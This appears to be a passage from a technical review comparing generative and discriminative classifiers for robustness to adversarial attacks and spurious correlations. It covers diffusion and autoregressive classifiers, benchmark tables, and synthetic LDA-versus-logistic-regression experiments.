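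RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and evaluating them takes a lot of computation. CausalDiff uses both. The adversarially trained networks use neither, so their AutoAttack figures are easier to trust. Adversarial training is therefore still the safer choice for L∞ attacks of a known size. Its main weakness is against types of attack not used in training, as its StAdv results show. Diffusion defences may have a real advantage there, but their StAdv figures need the same scrutiny as their other results. Their performance under natural distribution shift has to be judged separately, since no attacker is exploiting the gradient in that setting.

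Diffusion models have also become an important part of adversarial training. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training reached 55.27% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a somewhat smaller network that also trained on 20 million images from a diffusion model reached 67.31%. They then trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features as well, which raised accuracy to 67.86%. They also tried classifying directly from those features, with the noise held fixed, but this withstood only small perturbations. Their preferred method uses the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier needs no more computation to run than an ordinary network.

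## Large generative classifiers that use no causal graph

CausalDiff gives its diffusion network two latent factors and predicts the label from one of them. A simpler design gives the network only a candidate label, with no separate variable for the background or other nuisance factors, and measures how well that label explains the input. Its results show how well generative training can work without a causal graph.

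### Scoring an input under each label

To classify an image, a diffusion classifier adds random noise ε to it and has the network predict that noise once for each candidate label c. The right label should make the prediction more accurate. The score is

score(c) = −E[‖ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε‖²]

Here xₜ is the noisy image, ε̂ is the network's prediction, and the average is over many draws of noise at different strengths. The classifier chooses the label with the highest score, which only roughly approximates log p(x|c). In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) note that diffusion classifiers work better with equal weights on all noise levels than with the weights the true ELBO requires.

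An autoregressive classifier breaks the input into a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or codes for parts of an image. It predicts each token from the label and the tokens before it:

log p(x|c) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

One run of the network per label gives the whole sum, whereas a diffusion classifier needs many runs because it must average over the noise.

### Five tests of natural shift

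Li and colleagues, who argue that a generative classifier cannot rely on the background alone, tested this approach on five standard collections:

- **Waterbirds** asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land.
- **CelebA** asks whether a person in a celebrity photo is blond. Few of the blond people are men.
- **Camelyon** asks whether a tissue slide shows a tumour. The test slides come from a hospital not in the training data.
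- **FMoW** asks what a satellite image shows. The test images come from later years, and the score is for the worst region of the world.
- **CivilComments** asks whether an online comment is toxic. Mentions of demographic groups are correlated with toxicity.

They trained diffusion models for the images and a small language model for the comments. They compared these with ordinary discriminative networks and three methods for reducing reliance on spurious cues. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and uses it to find the examples a second network should focus on. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains again with the high-loss examples repeated. Class balancing trains the network on every class equally often.

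Li and colleagues assumed that nobody knows the shift in advance, so they chose each method's settings and stopping point by its average per-class accuracy on data like the training data. The table gives accuracy on such data, then accuracy after the shift or in the worst group.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
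| Waterbirds | 88.8% → 32.2% | 86.4% → 28.9% | 88.1% → 32.9% | 90.8% → 31.6% | 96.8% → 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% → 50.5% | 90.8% → 34.0% | 91.9% → 42.1% | 94.1% → 68.9% | 91.2% → 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 66.3% | 88.1% → 65.8% | 95.2% → 78.3% | 98.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% → 27.5% | 49.6% → 31.0% | 52.1% → 31.8% | 39.3% → 26.1% | 62.8% → 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% → 53.3% | 87.9% → 49.4% | 89.2% → 55.6% | 90.1% → 58.1% | 79.8% → 61.4% |

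The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on shifted data in all five benchmarks, and on Waterbirds its accuracy was more than double that of the next-best model. It also had the highest in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, Camelyon and FMoW. Causal models usually trade some in-distribution accuracy for robustness.

Part of the Waterbirds result depends on outside data. The diffusion models work on compressed images, and the network that compresses them was already trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression fitted only to each benchmark's own images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still far above the competing methods. On Camelyon, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

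The discriminative networks had no such help, because Li and colleagues trained them from scratch. They tried a pretrained one only on CelebA, where it did better but closed little of the gap. The image networks also differed in size. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Making the discriminative networks larger did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped.

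On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifier was less accurate than ordinary training on familiar data but more accurate on the worst group. Li and colleagues call this effective robustness, meaning that accuracy under shift is higher than expected from the model's ordinary accuracy. But leaving p(y) out of Bayes' rule explains some of it more simply. They describe choosing the label under which the input is most probable, which ignores p(y). Only about 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, so leaving out p(y) multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about eight. The classifier then labels a comment toxic whenever its true probability of being toxic is above 11%, rather than 50%. This lower threshold causes more mistakes overall but fewer on toxic comments, which is the pattern in the table.

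Class balancing has a similar effect on a discriminative network, so it is the fairest comparison on these two datasets. The generative classifier beat it by 0.5 points on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments, but was less accurate on familiar data in both cases. The other three datasets provide stronger evidence for generative training.

### Why a small, reliable feature can lose to a large, unreliable one

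To find out why the two kinds of training differ, Li and colleagues made artificial data in which the label y is −1 or +1. Each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is normally distributed around y with a standard deviation of 0.15.
- The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where the number B sets its size.
- The noise features, 1,024 of them in the main experiment, have nothing to do with the label.

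The core feature alone is enough to classify practically every example correctly, because its sign is wrong only when it falls more than six standard deviations from its average. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class, with the same covariance matrix for both. The discriminative method was logistic regression.

LDA and logistic regression were about equally accurate on familiar data, but LDA was much more accurate on the minority of examples whose spurious feature points to the wrong label. LDA gave that feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it.

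This seems to conflict with the fact that exact Bayes' rule uses every correlation, including spurious ones. In this setting, the exact log-odds of the label +1 are

88.9 × (core feature) ± 2.2

The first number is 2/0.15². The second is the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, with a plus sign when the spurious feature is positive. A typical core feature is close to 1 or −1, so it counts about 40 times as much as the spurious one. Bayes' rule uses the spurious feature, but that feature almost never changes the answer. In the shape-and-background example, the background was the more reliable cue, so the same rule gave the label that the background indicated.

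Logistic regression would learn this formula too, given enough data. But with more features than examples, many sets of weights classify the training set perfectly. Gradient descent then tends towards the max-margin solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this solution favours features with large values.

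For example, suppose that there are 500 training examples, that the core feature is always 1 or −1, and that the spurious feature is 5 or −5. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. One that uses the spurious feature needs a weight of only 0.2, whose square is 0.04, but it misclassifies 50 examples. It can correct these by memorising the pattern of noise in each one. If that pattern has a length of about 20, as in the data of Holstege and colleagues, moving one example's score from −1 to +1 adds about (2/20)² = 0.01 to the sum of squared weights. Correcting all 50 adds about 0.5, which brings the sum to 0.54, roughly half that of the classifier that uses the core feature. The resulting classifier is correct on all its training data but wrong on new examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label, because their noise was not in the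 training data.

LDA avoids this because it divides out the scale of each feature, so B has no effect on its predictions. Whitening the data can give a discriminative classifier the same protection. Holstege and colleagues did this before fitting logistic regression, rescaling and recombining the features so that they were uncorrelated and had equal variance. On artificial data much like Li's, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and well above that of ordinary logistic regression when there were more. Their theorem covers the second case, and with their settings the core feature counts about 46 times as much as the spurious one. Whitening needs no graph, generative model or knowledge of the spurious cue, and they report that it also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

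### Where the generative advantage disappears

Li and colleagues then raised the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. LDA became less accurate than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The table shows what each rule would achieve with unlimited data.

| Rule, with a core standard deviation of 0.6 | All examples | Examples with a misleading spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
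| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Exact Bayes' rule | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| LDA | 96.2% | 63.1% |

Bayes' rule now relies noticeably on the spurious feature, since the core feature counts only about two and a half times as much. Logistic regression would converge to this rule. LDA does worse because it models the two-valued spurious feature as normally distributed, which raises that feature's contribution to the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.4. A generative classifier with wrong assumptions about the input can therefore rely on a shortcut more than the data justify.

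Which classifier does better also depends on the size of the noise features. In experiments with 32 training examples, LDA did better on both familiar and shifted data when the noise features were large, because logistic regression overfitted to them. Logistic regression did better on both when they were small. At intermediate sizes, if the spurious feature was strong enough, logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA on shifted data. Li and colleagues assign Waterbirds and FMoW to the large-noise case and CelebA and CivilComments to the intermediate one. They base this on the classifiers' results and didn't measure noise in the images or comments, so the assignment can't yet predict which method will do better on a new dataset.

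### Is it the noise, the order or the objective?

Autoregressive image models should also be robust if generative training itself makes classifiers robust. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (ICLR 2026) tested this with a model that describes an image as a series of token maps, from coarse to fine. Its classifier, A-VARC+, first uses six coarse maps to narrow 100 classes to ten with little compute. It then uses the full series to narrow the ten to three, and chooses among those by averaging over three slightly altered copies of the image.

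The averaging compensates for unstable tokens. A change too small to see altered 69% of the tokens and therefore the likelihood. Averaging over ten copies raised the accuracy of the basic classifier from 83.3% to 88.3%.

The table compares A-VARC+ with a diffusion classifier and two standard networks, all trained on ImageNet. Compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per image.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Diffusion | A-VARC+ |
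|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 91.9% | 94.2% | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| New photographs of the same kind | 83.4% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 44.0% | 52.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| Sketches | 45.5% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Objects in unusual positions | 34.7% | 36.3% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| Photographs chosen to fool ResNets | 2.0% | 21.7% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
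| Cost | 4.1 | 16.9 | 415,056 | 4,649 |

A-VARC+ takes 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,100 times more than ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also beats it on every test set except the photographs chosen to fool ResNets. The transformer ViT-B/16 beats both generative classifiers on every test set except sketches, where its deficit is small enough that it could be due to chance in a test of about 1,000 images.

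One step in building A-VARC+ was fine-tuning the model to make images more probable under the right label and less probable under a wrong one. Added to averaging, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 88.3% to 89.7% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 40.4% to 36.0%. Since neither A-VARC+ nor an older generative classifier did well on sketches, the researchers suggest that the robustness of diffusion classifiers comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective.

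Later results complicate that explanation. Sudakov and colleagues used an autoregressive model that can predict the parts of an image in any order, and averaged each label's score over 20 random orders. The table compares their largest model with a diffusion classifier and with DINOv2, a discriminative approach that learns features from unlabelled images and then fits a linear classifier to them. All three were trained on ImageNet and tested on all 1,000 classes.

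| Test images | DINOv2 | Diffusion | Any-order autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.7% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 48.6% | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| Sketches | 35.4% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 50.0% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Photographs chosen to fool ResNets | 34.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |

The any-order classifier beat diffusion on every row with up to 25 times less compute, without training on noisy images. A smaller version of the same network that always read from left to right and top to bottom reached 30.1% on sketches, compared with 40.6% for an any-order version of the same size. Both model p(x|y), so the objective alone cannot explain the difference. Sudakov and colleagues found that a single order tends to pick out one part of an object, while averaging over orders draws on its whole shape. They also prove that their objective matches, on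 average, that of a diffusion model that hides parts of an image instead of adding noise. Learning to restore damaged images, whether noisy or partly hidden, may therefore be what the robust models have in common.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested several models on images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape was 99% for the diffusion model Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion, 92% for the autoregressive model Parti and 96% for people. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21%, but adding diffusion-style noise to its images in both training and testing raised that to 78%.

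A stronger shape bias did not always come with higher accuracy. The noise that gave ResNet-50 its stronger shape bias also reduced its average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual images from 56% to 43%. A very large discriminative transformer had a shape bias of 87%, lower than Imagen's, but was 80% accurate on those sets, compared with 71% for Imagen. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generative training.

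Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, found that diffusion classifiers are also markedly less accurate on images from thinly covered parts of the training distribution. Common images dominate the training loss, so the model learns less about how rare ones arise. A cow on a beach may be one such rare image. Fine-tuning the model to generate more unusual images improved classification by up to 3.8%.

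### The dispute over text

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues argue that earlier studies often confused the type of classifier with its architecture. They also object to comparing LDA with logistic regression, because a formula gives LDA's solution directly, while logistic regression requires an iterative search.

They therefore compared two small networks of nearly equal size, trained with the same procedure on artificial data similar to Li's. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a MADE, had 18,440 and predicts each feature from the label and the earlier features. The discriminative network was consistently more accurate, both overall and in the worst group, and more data did not close the gap. As the researchers added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's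 fell only slightly. Two transformers that differed only in their objective and in which features each position could see showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that a generative objective does not guarantee robustness, but the models compared differ in more than their objective. MADE predicts each feature with a single bell curve. Given the label, the spurious feature has two peaks, a large one where it agrees with the label and a small one where it disagrees. Like LDA, MADE therefore gives the spurious feature too much weight, however much data it is trained on. The generative transformer also uses bell curves. A language model does not have this limitation because it assigns a separate probability to every possible token.

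Kasa and colleagues also used far fewer noise features (at most 64) than Li and colleagues (1,024). Logistic regression relied on the shortcut in Li's data because it had enough noise features to memorise the exceptions.

To test classifiers on real sentences, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews in the style of Gen Z slang or Shakespeare. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. At test time the style was random. GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, scored close to zero on its worst combination of style and sentiment, while the discriminative model BERT scored about 27%. The gap grew steadily as style and sentiment became more correlated in training. Because the two models differ in architecture and pretraining, Kasa and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

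They also used CivilComments, where their results contradict Li's. The table gives worst-group accuracy for pretrained models and for models of three sizes trained from scratch. The label-last model is a GPT-2 that learns to predict the text and then the label, so it classifies in one run.

| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
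| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The model that scored zero on the hardest subgroup had probably not learned to detect toxicity at all. Its overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are what a program would get by labeling every comment harmless. Kasa and colleagues describe the zero as complete failure on that subgroup, but it is not evidence that the model relied on mentions of a demographic group.

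Li and colleagues had run their own matched test on the same dataset, training one architecture with three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the discriminative model, 35.4% for the label-last model and 61.4% for the generative model. Their label-last model did no better than the discriminative one, whereas the label-last models of Kasa and colleagues were the best in their table at 30 and 120 million parameters. Li's generative model also had much lower overall accuracy than the other two, 79.8% compared with over 91%, while the generative models of Kasa and colleagues had about 90%.

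Different thresholds could explain much of this. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives common classes more weight. A model that calls more comments toxic will score higher on the worst group and lower overall, regardless of what it has learned about demographic groups. Settling the question would require comparing the classifiers at the same overall accuracy or false-alarm rate. Without that comparison, neither study shows which objective makes a text classifier rely less on shortcuts.

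### What this means for models with a graph

A causal classifier may beat an ordinary network because of generative training, noise in training or a better architecture. Comparing it with a generative classifier that has the same network but no separate nuisance variable would test this. Few of the causal models have been compared this way. In CSG's ablation on photographs, the merged model achieved most of the gain, and Li's results on Waterbirds and Camelyon make it more plausible that generative training can account for much of the gain elsewhere too.

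Separating the factors should matter least when the core feature is almost perfectly reliable, as in LaCIM's version of Colored MNIST. That dataset had no label errors, so a digit's shape always determined its label, and exact Bayes' rule would have ignored the colour. LaCIM's lead there shows that it learned from limited data better than its rivals did, but a good generative classifier without a causal graph might have done as well.

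The original Colored MNIST is a harder test for a classifier without a graph. Colour agrees with the label more often than shape does in both training sets, so a generative classifier that modelled the pooled training images perfectly and applied Bayes' rule would predict from colour. It would score 10% on the test set, where colour usually disagrees with the label. A larger generative model would not help, because it would only come closer to this one. iCaRL did far better because it used the difference between the training sets.

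A graph also allows some corrections after training. Any generative classifier can adapt to new label frequencies, but one that models only p(x|y) needs new training data if cows start to appear on beaches, because it has no separate factor for how often each background accompanies each label. CSG has such a factor and can update it from unlabelled photographs if it has separated the cow from the background correctly.
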